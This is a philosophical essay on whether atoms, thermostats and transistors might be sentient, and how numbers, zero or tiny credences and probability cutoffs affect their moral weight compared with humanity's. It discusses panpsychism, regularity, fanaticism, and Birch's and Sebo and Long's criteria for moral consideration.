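Roelofs and Kuske also give reasons to think that pleasure and pain, at least, require a brain. Tissue damage doesn't hurt if an anaesthetic stops it from affecting the brain. What feels good can also differ from what serves an organism's biological goals. For example, people who use contraception may be delighted not to reproduce. Brains can also weigh several drives against one another, which gives us evidence about pleasure and displeasure that we can't get from electrons.

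Roelofs and Kuske conclude that the ethical consequences of panpsychism are mostly moderate. Particles would have moral standing only if every kind of experience conferred it, or if particles had the kind that does. Panpsychists who reject both ideas might become surer that insects matter and more open to the idea that plants do. Keith Frankish goes further and argues that if consciousness is everywhere, it can't have ethical significance in itself. Roelofs and Kuske find this somewhat plausible but expect few panpsychists to agree, because the case for panpsychism relies on the idea that consciousness is deep and important.

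The moderate conclusion makes sense for people who act on the version of panpsychism they find most likely. But someone who acts on expected welfare also has to count the less likely versions. If they give a 5 per cent chance to the idea that particles feel pain, the atoms' expected total is only twenty times smaller than if they were certain of it.

Coleman (2025), in *Panpsychism’s problem of evil?*, argues that panpsychists should also worry about beings inside their own heads. His paper includes a letter from "Vincent", who believes he is Coleman's visual cortex. Vincent processes whatever Coleman looks at, day and night, without any choice. By his count, he has several billion neurons, while a cat's brain has about 300 million. If consciousness develops along with physical complexity, as many panpsychists think, it is hard to see why the cat would have a mind and Vincent would not. Panpsychists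 could adopt a rule that gives minds to whole animals and never to parts of brains, but Coleman thinks the only reason to adopt it would be to exclude Vincent.

Vincent says he is frustrated but not in much pain. He complains that a mind as sophisticated as his should have freedom and a body of its own. Coleman calls this objective suffering and compares it to that of a slave who is content but still badly off. An electron could hardly suffer in this way, because it has no sophisticated abilities to go to waste. Coleman's letter also mentions the brain's circuits for pain and nausea, which might feel much worse than Vincent does.

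Inner subjects like Vincent exist only where there are brains, so they would add to the weight of humans and animals, not of atoms. If every person contained a thousand of them and each counted as much as a person, humanity's weight would be about a thousand times greater, and the break-even value for atoms would rise from 10⁻⁷⁰ to about 10⁻⁶⁷.

Universalism would make such counting almost hopeless. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the number of possible collections of those neurons has about 26 billion digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has only 81. If every collection were a separate subject, one brain would contain vastly more subjects than the observable universe has atoms, and counting collections of the brain's atoms would add even more.

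Coleman reports that Roelofs denies that overlapping subjects count separately in the usual way. On this view, if a person and part of that person's brain share a single pain, we don't have the same reasons to relieve it as if two separate people were in pain. Coleman objects that two subjects must experience the pain twice. If conjoined twins shared a tumour, he says, doctors would have to treat each twin as a patient. But twins can have different fears and wishes, whereas two collections that differ by a single neuron presumably feel almost exactly the same. If Coleman's objection applies even to such collections, a universalist has to count the same headache an astronomical number of times.

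### People who feel no pain

Vinding first argues against suffering in simple physical systems by pointing to people with rare genetic conditions who seem never to feel pain, or never to suffer. Their brains contain the same kinds of particles and cells as everyone else's, and process information in many of the same basic ways. He concludes that none of these is enough to produce suffering. He adds that anyone's painless moments provide the same sort of evidence.

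A critic could reply that such a person's brain might still contain suffering that the person can't access, such as the suffering of Coleman's inner subjects. Vinding answers that the brain processes behind these people's own experiences also involve countless particles, cells and signals. If suffering were built into all such processes, it should presumably show up in those experiences.

This is good evidence against the idea that a person feels whatever their particles feel. But particles could suffer without anyone else feeling it. In Goff's example, every particle in a brain is in slight pain, but it doesn't follow that the person is. Similarly, a table contains an enormous number of charged particles but usually has almost no overall charge.

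The amounts would also be too small for a person to notice, even if all the suffering in their atoms reached their awareness. A human body has roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. At the break-even value of 10⁻⁷⁰, their combined suffering would be less than 10⁻⁴² of a person's. Painless moments are therefore evidence against intense suffering in particles, but not against the tiny amount atoms would need to outweigh humanity.

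Vinding's examples do more to weaken the reasoning about Jane's leg. Particles with unpleasant micro-experiences may help to produce her agony, but a person who feels no pain has the same kinds of particles in a different arrangement. If the arrangement determines whether anyone is in pain, it is more plausible that the arrangement also produces the unpleasantness, and there is less reason to attribute any to the particles.

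His second argument comes from the biology of pain. Researchers have linked suffering in animals to specific genes and neural structures. If very simple processes were enough for suffering, Vinding would expect it to accompany a much wider range of processes. He compares suffering to wanting to see Taylor Swift in concert to share it on Instagram. Nobody is agnostic about whether electrons want this, because everybody can see how much the desire requires. Vinding thinks people are more open to the idea that electrons suffer because they don't appreciate how much machinery suffering requires.

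He concedes that suffering is a much broader category, so the doubt about it should be weaker. Another difference is that wanting to go to a concert requires the idea of a concert, which an electron can't have, while it isn't obvious that suffering requires any idea. A panpsychist could also say that some of the machinery in animals serves only to let them notice their suffering and act on it. The biology is therefore a reason for a much lower credence in suffering particles, but it doesn't determine how low that credence should be.

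Neither of Vinding's arguments counts against bare consciousness in particles. An electron could have a plain, constant experience of red even if nothing without a brain can suffer. A panpsychist who accepts Goff's picture of consciousness as a light that never quite goes out could therefore agree with everything Vinding says about pain.

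## Whether credence in a sentient thermostat may be exactly zero

Vinding's arguments give people reason to lower their credence that simple systems suffer, but the number of atoms can make up for almost any credence above zero. The exception is a credence of exactly zero, because zero times any number is zero. Most people would say there is no chance that a thermostat feels anything, but many philosophers think a rational person can't be that sure.

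### Why a zero can't move

These philosophers rely on regularity, the principle that a rational person gives zero credence only to what is impossible. David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), required it of any reasonable person's starting credences. He found the assumption convenient, but he required it mainly because anyone who violated it would "stubbornly refuse to believe" some claims whatever the evidence.

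The stubbornness follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a credence. Let H be the hypothesis that thermostats are sentient and E any evidence with a probability above zero:

**P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)**

**P(H given E) = P(E given H) × 0 ÷ P(E) = 0**

Suppose scientists found a theory that explained human experience in detail, passed every test and implied that thermostats feel something. Suppose also that this evidence were a trillion times more likely if thermostats are sentient than if they are not. It would raise a credence of one in a trillion in their sentience to about one half, but would leave a credence of zero unchanged.

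In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) examines this argument and others. One is that a person whose credence in H is zero should think it fair to give away a ticket that obliges them to pay a dollar if H is true. Unless they are certain that H is false, they have accepted a possible loss with no possible gain. Another is that zero is the lowest possible credence, so a person who gives it to H treats a sentient thermostat as no more likely than a round square.

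Easwaran rejects all of these arguments. He thinks a person's state of belief includes the possibilities they haven't ruled out as well as their numerical credences, and that these possibilities can break ties. Someone with zero credence in H can refuse to give away the ticket because they might lose by doing so. As for stubbornness, some theories of probability let people learn things they had given zero credence, and learning one such thing can raise their credence in another. A credence of zero can therefore rise in principle, but only through evidence that also started at zero. The imagined theory of experience wouldn't qualify, because hardly anyone would give its discovery a credence of exactly zero.

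### Darts and endless heads

The best-known counterexamples to regularity involve infinitely many possibilities. In one, a dart with an infinitely fine point is thrown at random at a board and could land exactly on the vertical line through the centre. The dart has a 1/100 chance of landing in a strip around that line a hundredth as wide as the board, and a smaller chance of landing on the line itself, which is only part of the strip. The same reasoning applies to a strip of any width, so the chance of hitting the line is smaller than every positive fraction, and the only ordinary number that small is zero. Similarly, a fair coin tossed for ever could land heads every time, but the probability of this is at most 1/2ⁿ for every whole number *n*, so it must also be zero if it is an ordinary number.

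Lewis's answer was to allow infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive fraction. The mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s that a consistent number system, the hyperreals, contains such quantities. Timothy Williamson argued in *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?* (2007) that they don't solve the problem:

1. Toss one fair coin every second for ever. Start tossing a second fair coin one second later. Let *x* be the probability that the first coin always lands heads.
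2. The second coin's tosses are just like the first coin's except for the starting time, so the probability that it always lands heads is also *x*.
3. From the second toss onwards, the first coin's tosses take place at the same moments as the second coin's. The probability that all of those land heads is therefore *x* too.
4. For the first coin always to land heads, its first toss must land heads, with probability ½, and so must all the rest, with probability *x*. So *x* = ½*x*.

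The only solution is *x* = 0, even if *x* is allowed to be infinitesimal. Defenders of regularity have to deny that the three runs of heads are equally likely, and Easwaran notes that Ruth Weintraub has done so. Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, argued that earlier work had refuted the proof before Williamson published it.

Infinitesimals have other problems. According to *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, shifting or rotating a set of outcomes can change its regular probability. In *Staying Regular?*, Alan Hájek describes an arms race in which one side adds finer numbers and the other adds more possibilities. He credits Alexander Pruss with proving that the side adding possibilities can always win. Easwaran doubts that people could have infinitesimal credences. Mathematicians can prove that the hyperreals exist but can't construct a specific example,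 and he doesn't see how ordinary physical facts about a person could determine which infinitesimal their credence is.

### A few theories instead of a continuum

These examples are good reason to think that possible things can have probability zero, but they don't seem to justify zero credence in sentient thermostats. Each line the dart could hit has to get so little probability because there are infinitely many, none likelier than another, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The claim that thermostats are sentient belongs to a few rival theories of consciousness, and a person doesn't have to divide their credence among infinitely many equally good alternatives. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, observes that endless coin tosses and continuous spinners don't come up in scientific practice either.

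Someone can justify a tiny credence by counting a finite number of equally likely alternatives. A pack of cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so before looking at a well-shuffled pack, a person should give any particular order a credence of about 10⁻⁶⁸. That defence isn't available for an equally small credence in thermostat sentience, because nobody could list 10⁶⁸ theories of consciousness that are each as plausible as one on which thermostats feel something.

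The reasoning about the dart can also lead to the opposite conclusion. Suppose someone places a thermostat's welfare capacity on a continuous scale that starts at zero, and spreads their credence smoothly along it. Every exact value then gets credence zero, including the value zero, so they end up certain that thermostats are sentient. They can avoid this by treating zero as a special point, because every theory that denies experience to thermostats puts them there. But then they are comparing theories again, and the theories that attribute experience to thermostats need a share of the credence too.

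An infinitesimal credence in a thermostat's sentience would satisfy regularity and prevent swamping by any finite population with finite welfare, since even 10⁸⁰ times an infinitesimal is infinitesimal. But there is no continuum of possibilities here to justify it. Easwaran also shows that an infinitesimal credence is about as hard to raise as a credence of zero, because only evidence that itself had an infinitesimal or zero credence could bring it to an ordinary level. Replacing zero with an infinitesimal in order to keep an open mind would therefore achieve almost nothing.

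### Whether the claim is a category mistake

Some claims deserve credence zero even though they break no rule of formal logic. Hájek's examples include "Clinton is the number 17". Philosophers call this a category mistake, because a person isn't the kind of thing that could be a number. "The thermostat is in pain" might be another. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that we can say something has sensations only if it is a living human being or resembles and behaves like one. People learn the word "pain" from injuries, winces and cries. On this view, someone who wonders whether a thermostat is in pain has misunderstood the word rather than discovered a remote possibility.

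This would explain why the question sounds silly to so many people. But nobody who understands the words thinks Clinton might be a number, whereas Chalmers presumably understood the word "experience" when he suggested that thermostats might have some. The way people learn a word also doesn't settle what it applies to. People first used "star" for points of light in the night sky, and the Sun turned out to be a star. Someone who finds Wittgenstein's view convincing might be 95 per cent sure that the claim about thermostats is a category mistake, but they still have to decide what to do with the other 5 per cent.

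### What is impossible and what a person can rule out

A theory of consciousness could also allow a credence of zero. If sentience by its nature requires a living body, then no possible world contains a sentient thermostat. Lewis defined regularity in terms of possible worlds, so on his definition a person may give such a thermostat credence zero.

Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* explains why this definition is too lenient. Many philosophers think that water couldn't have been anything but H₂O, yet chemists had to discover that it was. A person who was certain of it before anyone had done the chemistry would have been right by luck. Someone who is certain of the true theory of consciousness today would also be right by luck. Their credence should depend on what they can rule out, and there may be many impossible things that they can't rule out.

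*Frege's puzzle and the objects of credence* (Chalmers, 2011) supports this separation with cases in which people think of one thing in two ways. An ancient astronomer might have been sure that the evening star was visible but unsure whether the morning star was, although both are Venus. Chalmers therefore ties credences to scenarios that are possible as far as the thinker can tell.

Much depends on how strictly we understand "rule out". If a person can rule out whatever they are already certain is false, then anyone certain that thermostats feel nothing satisfies regularity. Tang objects that this version forbids nothing. If a person can rule out whatever they know to be false, then Searle could say that he knows thermostats have no minds. Tang replies to such claims that even if people know that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE, their evidence isn't beyond all challenge, and giving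 the claim a credence of 1 would mean refusing to reconsider if geologists found a crater of the right age.

Tang proposes that people should be certain of a claim only if they can tell, by reasoning alone, that they couldn't be both certain of it and wrong. "I exist" may pass this test, but "thermostats feel nothing" fails because there is nothing incoherent about being certain of it and wrong.

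Uncertainty about theories keeps the credence above zero, even if nearly all theories exclude thermostats. Lewis uses a coin that may be biased to show how to combine them. If someone gives 27 per cent credence to a 50 per cent chance of heads, 22 per cent to a 35 per cent chance and 51 per cent to an 80 per cent chance, their credence in heads should be the weighted average, 62 per cent. Similarly, someone might give 99.9 per cent credence to theories on which thermostats can't feel anything, and the remaining 0.1 per cent to a form of panpsychism on which thermostats are conscious and have a 1 per cent chance of feeling good or bad. Their credence that thermostats are sentient is then 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a hundred thousand.

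To reach zero, they would have to be certain that every theory of the second kind is false. David Christensen has argued that even someone who has never made a mistake balancing a chequebook shouldn't be certain they haven't made one this time, and theories of consciousness are much harder to check.

### Leaving thermostats out of the model

Greco (2025), in *Humility and Complexity*, gives a different defence of zero. He argues that nobody could follow regularity, because there are far too many coherent hypotheses to give each one a probability and keep it up to date. People instead reason about a simplified "small world". A poker player considers the 52 standard cards and leaves out the possibility that an opponent holds the earl of quills. The probabilities inside the player's model add up to 1, so everything outside it gets zero.

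This kind of zero can be revised. If the opponent puts down an earl of quills, the player abandons the model and builds a new one. Greco thinks open-mindedness consists in this readiness to change models, and he doubts that a rule about probabilities can capture it. That seems a good answer to Lewis. It also explains how a charity choosing between mosquito nets and better conditions for hens can leave out thermostats without being dogmatic.

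The defence is weaker once somebody has raised the argument about numbers. The poker player can leave out strange cards because they are very unlikely to affect the right bet. But if the arithmetic is sound, even a minute credence in the sentience of transistors could reverse the charity's decision. Greco admits that nobody has a good account of what people should include in their small worlds, so he can't tell the charity whether to include transistors, and it needs some other reason to leave them out.

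### A range of credences, or none

People who dislike choosing a single number can use a range. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek 2003) describes a person whose credence that the footballer Diego Maradona will win an Oscar ranges from ½ to ¾. A set of precise credences represents this opinion, and each is one legitimate way of making it precise. Similarly, a person's credence that transistors are sentient might range from zero to one in a million.

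If a sentient transistor would have as much welfare at stake as a human, that range puts the expected total for 10²² transistors anywhere from zero to 10¹⁶ human equivalents, a million times the human population. The choice then depends on the decision rule. Under one possible rule, people must put transistors first only if every credence in the range supports doing so. That rule wouldn't require them to prioritise transistors, but it wouldn't require them to put humans first either, since the top of the range supports prioritising transistors. A rule of guarding against the worst case would put transistors first. Easwaran mentions Adam Elga's argument that there is no reasonable way to make decisions with imprecise credences.

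The range produces this disagreement as long as it extends below the break-even value of 10⁻¹² for transistors, whether or not it includes zero. Including zero also brings back the problem that no evidence can raise a credence of zero. Evidence a million times likelier if transistors are sentient than if they aren't would raise the top of the range to about one half but leave the bottom at zero.

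Hájek distinguishes having a very wide range of credences from having no credence at all. He thinks that if someone refuses to assign a probability, any number or range would misrepresent their opinion. McClelland's distrust of estimates of AI consciousness could lead someone to refuse in the case of thermostats. They would then deny the argument's first premise without claiming that thermostats feel nothing.

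Someone whose credence in a claim is undefined can't calculate an expected value that depends on it. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek imagines a choice between nothing and an option that pays a million dollars if a certain claim is true. The option is obviously better, since it can't do any harm, but someone with an undefined credence in the claim can't use expected value to show this. Leaving credence in sentient transistors undefined would affect far more choices, because almost any large project changes how much people use computers. The expected values of these projects would all contain an unknown term, so we couldn't even rank a project that saves five people above one that saves a single person. Agreeing to drop the unknown term would have the same effect as setting it to zero.

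### Positive expected welfare for everything

If no one can justify a credence of zero, every object has a positive expected capacity for welfare, since that capacity can't be negative. Critics can use this result against the case for AI welfare, but one contributor to an online discussion of the subject accepted it, stating it in terms of a system's welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst that the system can feel.

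The reasoning is valid and needs only a credence above zero. But the contributor also suggested that if "sentient" means having a positive expected range, then AI systems are already sentient and the only question is how much. That is a poor definition, because a lottery ticket has a positive expected prize even though most tickets win nothing. It would also make a stone's sentience depend on whether the person judging it is certain that stones aren't sentient.

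The argument for regularity doesn't establish how large the credence should be. A credence of 10⁻²⁰⁰ that atoms are sentient satisfies regularity, and even if each sentient atom mattered as much as a person, the 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would together count for 10⁻¹²⁰ of one human. Regularity therefore supports the first premise of the argument about simple systems but not the third, that the systems are numerous enough to make up for the small credence.

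Thermostats are too few to outweigh humanity, so nobody needs a credence anywhere near that low for them. For atoms, on the figures in Tomasik's Reducing Suffering essay, even a credence of 10⁻⁶⁹ is large enough for them to outweigh humanity if a sentient atom would matter as much as a person. Someone defending a lower figure could try multiplying the probabilities of separate assumptions, since they can't count alternatives as they could with the pack of cards. If each assumption had one chance in a thousand given the ones before it, they would need 24 of them to get below 10⁻⁷⁰. The panpsychist case for suffering atoms seems to need only a handful, such as that experience is fundamental, that atoms have experiences of their own and that these can feel bad.

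Anyone who reaches such a figure also has to consider the chance that they have made a mistake, which is surely much greater than 10⁻⁷⁰. Most mistakes wouldn't mean that atoms are sentient, since a person can be wrong about consciousness in many ways that have nothing to do with physics. But if even one in a trillion trillion did, their credence should be far above the break-even value. They would then need a reason to expect much less welfare in each atom, or a reason not to act on so small a probability.

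## Whether very small probabilities may be ignored

A person who can't justify a credence of zero might still be allowed to act as if it were zero. Few people change their plans because a meteorite might hit them. A probability cutoff makes this habit a rule. Anyone who adopts one can grant that atoms might be sentient, accept how many there are, and still put humans first. But it is hard to say where the cutoff should be, and why a possibility just below it should count for nothing.

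### One in a thousand

In *Moral consideration for AI systems by 2030*, Sebo and Long (2023) argue that people owe some moral consideration to anything that has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being conscious, given the evidence. They compare ignoring such a chance to driving drunk, which is wrong even if the chance of killing someone is only one in a thousand. Many people would also oppose a particle collider that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating a black hole and destroying the planet.

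These examples show that a risk of one in a thousand can matter, but they don't show that smaller risks can be ignored. Sebo and Long chose a high threshold to avoid being accused of rigging the argument in favour of AI, and they think the true threshold is much lower. They cite a list compiled by the philosopher Bradley Monton, in which most proposed thresholds lie between one in ten thousand and one in ten quadrillion.

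If a being's chance of being conscious is above the cutoff, Sebo and Long require only that people ask whether their actions might harm it. They leave open how much weight to give the answer. On an expected value principle, a being with one chance in a thousand of being conscious gets a thousandth of the weight it would have if it were certain to be conscious. On a precautionary principle, people assume that the harm will happen and ask whether the benefits of the action justify it. If someone combined the precautionary principle with a cutoff, a being would go from no weight to full weight as its chance of being conscious passed the cutoff.

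Sebo and Long are concerned with AI systems that might exist by 2030, but their reasoning also applies to much simpler things. Some theorists think that processing information is enough for consciousness, and very simple systems such as thermostats do that too. Others think that minimal representations are enough, in which case a simple robot that perceives objects and acts on what it perceives might be conscious. Sebo and Long think there is at least a one in a thousand chance that some undemanding condition of this kind is sufficient and that AI systems meet it now or will soon. Anyone who gives that much credence to the first view alone must also accept at least a one in a thousand chance that thermostats are conscious.

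Sebo and Long use consciousness as a proxy for moral standing because they expect consciousness to be the main obstacle for AI, and good and bad feelings to be an easier step. This expectation is less plausible for a thermostat, whose chance of sentience could be well below their threshold even if its chance of consciousness were above it.

Sebo's *Moral Circle Explosion* surveys living things from vertebrates to plants and gives both nematodes and plants a "low but non-zero" probability of sentience. He expects that people will be responsible for considering quintillions of possibly sentient beings. He advises considering every being with a non-negligible chance of mattering and, all else equal, prioritizing the likelier ones. This doesn't settle which beings to prioritize when the less likely ones are a trillion times more numerous, because all else is then not equal.

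Whether a cutoff prevents swamping also depends on where it is set. Suppose a sentient transistor would have as much welfare at stake as a human, so that transistors outweigh humanity at any credence above 10⁻¹². A cutoff of one in ten thousand would let people ignore a credence of one in a million, which would otherwise put transistors far ahead. A cutoff of 10⁻¹⁶ would make no difference for transistors, because it removes only credences that were already too small for swamping. It would matter a great deal for atoms, which outweigh humanity at any credence above 10⁻⁷⁰.

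### Evidence instead of a number

Jonathan Birch avoids choosing a probability threshold by asking whether a system is a "sentience candidate". According to the definition that Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong quote, the evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and it must be rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions. It is reckless or negligent to put a candidate at risk of suffering without considering which precautions are proportionate. Systems that fall short may still be "investigation priorities".

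| Birch's classification | Systems |
|---|---|
| Sentience candidates | All adult vertebrates; octopuses, squid and cuttlefish; crabs, lobsters, crayfish and some shrimps; adult insects; human fetuses from the second trimester; lab-grown brain tissue with a working brainstem or an artificial equivalent; AI systems with the computational markers of sentience given by certain functionalist theories |
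| Investigation priorities | Insect larvae, spiders, snails and slugs, nematodes, the remaining shrimps |
| Neither | Plants, bacteria |

The second requirement makes this test different from a probability cutoff. Someone might think there is a 5 per cent chance that particles suffer, far above Sebo and Long's threshold, and still have no evidence about what would make things worse for a particle. Particles would then fail Birch's test. Thermostats would fail it too, unless someone could show that a cold room is bad for them. A species can also fail because scientists have neglected it, and Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some investigation priorities might be just as sentient as the candidates.

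Someone still has to judge which possibilities are realistic. Birch includes adult insects because they all have a brain structure called the central complex, and leaves out larvae because theirs isn't fully developed. He calls this a judgement call, though not an arbitrary one, and accepts that other expert panels could easily decide differently. The reviewers note that a more popular class of theories holds that consciousness depends on the connections within a brain more than on any particular region. They think it takes "a sensitive nose" to separate credible evidence from mere speculation.

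A blurred boundary can still leave clear cases on either side, and a thermostat is much further from the boundary than a maggot is. Birch's reason for leaving out remote theories is more of a problem. He says there are too many of them, with practical implications so varied that they would derail a citizens' discussion. That is a sensible way to set an agenda, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks that more is at stake under one of the excluded theories than in everything on the agenda combined.

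### Pascal's Hell

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) shows why the idea is still appealing, with a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Satan will create a vast number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then Satan will repeat the offer. The coin is so biased that the chance of getting even one head in 20 million tosses is one in a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). But Satan can always promise enough planets to make the expected value favourable, so Pascal keeps accepting, and humanity almost certainly faces a billion years of torture. Someone who sacrificed people for atoms on a credence of 10⁻⁶⁹ that atoms are sentient would be making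 the same kind of choice.

Monton argues that such chances may be ignored because people live only once. Maximising expected value works well over a long enough series of independent gambles, but a human life is too short for one-in-a-trillion gambles to average out. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) replies that this argument suits choices about one's own life better than moral choices, because many people make moral decisions, and if enough of them take long shots, some will succeed.

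Wilkinson also distrusts the feeling that tiny chances don't matter. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million. These studies show that people often treat different small risks alike. They are weaker evidence against the reaction to Pascal's Hell, because readers know the odds there are terrible and still find Pascal's choice mad. But readers may also be unable to imagine a prize big enough to make up for those odds.

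### Two options a hair apart

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that refusing to act on tiny probabilities also has implausible consequences. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks worthwhile, because it multiplies the prize by ten and reduces the chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

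Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory must be reckless, be timid, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A reckless theory gives up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one. A timid theory sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with both recklessness and timidity. A reckless person, for example, would prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward.

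A cutoff is a timid rule, and it is at its worst near the line. Suppose a company that uses a cutoff of one in a thousand can run a job on either of two kinds of chip:

- **Chip A** has a 0.1001 per cent chance of being sentient. If it is, the job will cause one hour of pain.
- **Chip B** has a 0.0999 per cent chance of being sentient. If it is, the job will cause a trillion hours of equally bad pain.

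The expected pain is about 0.001 hours for A and about a billion hours for B. But the company has to count the risk to A and may ignore the risk to B, so the rule favours B. The two probabilities differ by two in a million, which is too little for anyone to detect in their own opinions about chips. Beckstead and Thomas consider rules of this kind strange for benefits and untenable for suffering.

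Realistic estimates can just as easily fall on either side of the line. In a 2020 survey that Sebo and Long cite, about 6 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards panpsychism alone. Suppose someone's credence that atoms are conscious is also 6 per cent. They then need to estimate the chance that a conscious atom's experience feels good or bad, and nobody has evidence that favours 2 per cent over 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, their credence in sentient atoms is 0.06 per cent, and they may ignore atoms. At 2 per cent, it is 0.12 per cent, and atoms outweigh humanity unless each has less than about 10⁻⁶⁷ of a human's welfare at stake.

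A vague cutoff would avoid some of this false precision, but possibilities clearly above it would still count. If we have a 0.2 per cent credence that transistors feel as much as humans do, their expected welfare is two billion times humanity's. A cutoff therefore stops only the possibilities below it from outweighing human priorities, and many people who take panpsychism seriously have credences above it.

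The simplest cutoffs also depend on how people describe the possibilities. If someone divides their 0.12 per cent credence in sentient atoms equally among ten versions of panpsychism, each version gets 0.012 per cent and the cutoff lets them ignore all ten. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at each end whose combined probability is below the cutoff. This rule counts the ten versions together, so dividing the credence makes no difference, but the problem with the two chips remains.

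Kosonen also discusses how people who ignore small probabilities can make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off. For example, suppose a charity ignores chances below one in a thousand. It prefers a project to help a vast number of chips, which have a one-in-500 chance of being sentient, to one that would save a single human life. Now suppose that both projects depend on the same permit, which has a one-in-ten chance of being granted. The chance that the chip project will help anyone falls to one in 5,000, so the charity ignores it and pays a small fee to switch to the other project. If the permit is granted, the chance is one in 500 again, and the charity pays a second fee to switch back. If the permit is refused, the charity has wasted the first fee.

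The charity could avoid this problem by applying the cutoff only to its credence that the chips are sentient, which the permit doesn't affect. But Sebo and Long also apply their cutoff to the effects of actions. They suggest that if a being has a one in forty chance of mattering, and an action has a one in forty chance of harming it if it does matter, people who use their cutoff may be allowed to ignore the resulting risk of one in 1,600.

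Some philosophers look for a position between acting on tiny probabilities and ignoring them. *In Defense of Moderation* (Barrett 2024) argues that some of the arguments against moderate theories are a problem only for the less plausible of those theories. According to a summary of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney favours a view on which people's preferences may be incomplete, so that they needn't rank a sure benefit against a tiny chance of an enormous one. On such a view, a person might be allowed to devote their life to atoms, but nobody would have to put atoms ahead of humanity or humanity ahead of atoms.

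### All thermostats or none

Ignoring small risks one at a time is dangerous when the risks are independent. If a million people drive drunk and each has a one in ten thousand chance of killing somebody, about a hundred people will die, even though each driver could call their own risk negligible. Pruss (2022) regards this as probably the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities. He suggests applying the probability cutoff to a whole policy instead of to each decision.

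Thermostats are different because, as with transistors, whether one is sentient is almost perfectly correlated with whether the rest are. If a single thermostat has a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient, the chance that at least one thermostat is sentient is still about one in a million, and making more of them will not raise it above the threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

Kosonen's *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* points out a usual objection to cutoffs, which is that ignoring small probabilities for each individual can give a different result from ignoring them for the whole population. The results differ for drunk drivers, because each driver poses a small risk but it is nearly certain that some of them will cause harm. The results agree for thermostats, so a person who ignores the probability that one is sentient can consistently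 ignore it for all of them, and the objection doesn't apply.

The correlation also weakens Wilkinson's reply to Monton. If a million people each back a different long shot, a few of them may succeed. But if they all devote their savings to transistors, they are betting on the same fact about consciousness, so either they all help or they all waste their money. Wilkinson could still say that the bet is worth making, because correlation doesn't change expected welfare, but he can't argue that such bets succeed in the end.

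Having more systems can still raise the probability of causing harm, up to a limit. Suppose that either all of a hundred systems of one kind matter or none do, with a 2.5 per cent chance that they all matter. If they do, an action has an independent 2.5 per cent chance of harming each one. The overall chance of harming at least one that matters is about 2.3 per cent, compared with 0.06 per cent for a single system. Adding more systems brings it closer to 2.5 per cent, the chance that they matter at all, but never above it.

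Considering many kinds of system could also raise the chance that at least one kind is sentient. If ten kinds each had an independent one-in-5,000 chance of sentience, that chance would be about one in 500, which is above Sebo and Long's threshold. But the chances for thermostats, logic gates and atoms aren't independent, because all three would be sentient if a sufficiently broad form of panpsychism were true. The more the chances depend on the same theory, the less each additional kind raises the total.

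### A tiny amount for certain

A probability cutoff doesn't change the conclusion for someone who holds Tomasik's graded view and is sure that every system has a tiny degree of sentience. If each transistor certainly has a billionth of a human's welfare at stake, transistors outweigh humanity a thousand to one, and there is no small probability to ignore. Tail discounting makes no difference either, because there is only one possible outcome and so no extreme outcomes to set aside.

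People who suspect that the graded view is right face almost the same problem. If they give a 1 per cent chance to the version with those weights, the transistors' expected welfare is 10¹¹ human equivalents, ten times humanity's. A one-in-a-thousand cutoff would let them ignore this version only if they were more than 99.9 per cent sure it was false.

They could instead ignore any amount of welfare below a stated size. But on the graded view the harm to each transistor does happen, so they couldn't defend this cutoff by saying that the harm is unlikely.

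## Whether sentience requires a minimum of organisation

Cutoffs don't explain why a system just below the line should count for nothing. A structural requirement would, by setting a minimum of internal organisation that a system must have to be a candidate for sentience. If atoms and transistors lack that organisation, their numbers don't matter.

Theories of consciousness are the natural place to look for such a minimum, because a system can suffer only if it can have experiences. Most of these theories came from research on human brains, but many of them, read literally, describe something that a system with only a few parts can do.

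### Theories that a few neurons satisfy

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, described a tiny network that satisfies the criteria for each leading theory of consciousness. Some researchers link consciousness to recurrent processing, in which signals loop back to the cells that sent them. Two neurons that excite each other form such a loop. Others link it to one pattern of activity suppressing its rivals, which takes only seven neurons. If consciousness depends on a link between perception and action, a thermostat qualifies. Two neurons can model it, one sensing the temperature and the other switching the heater.

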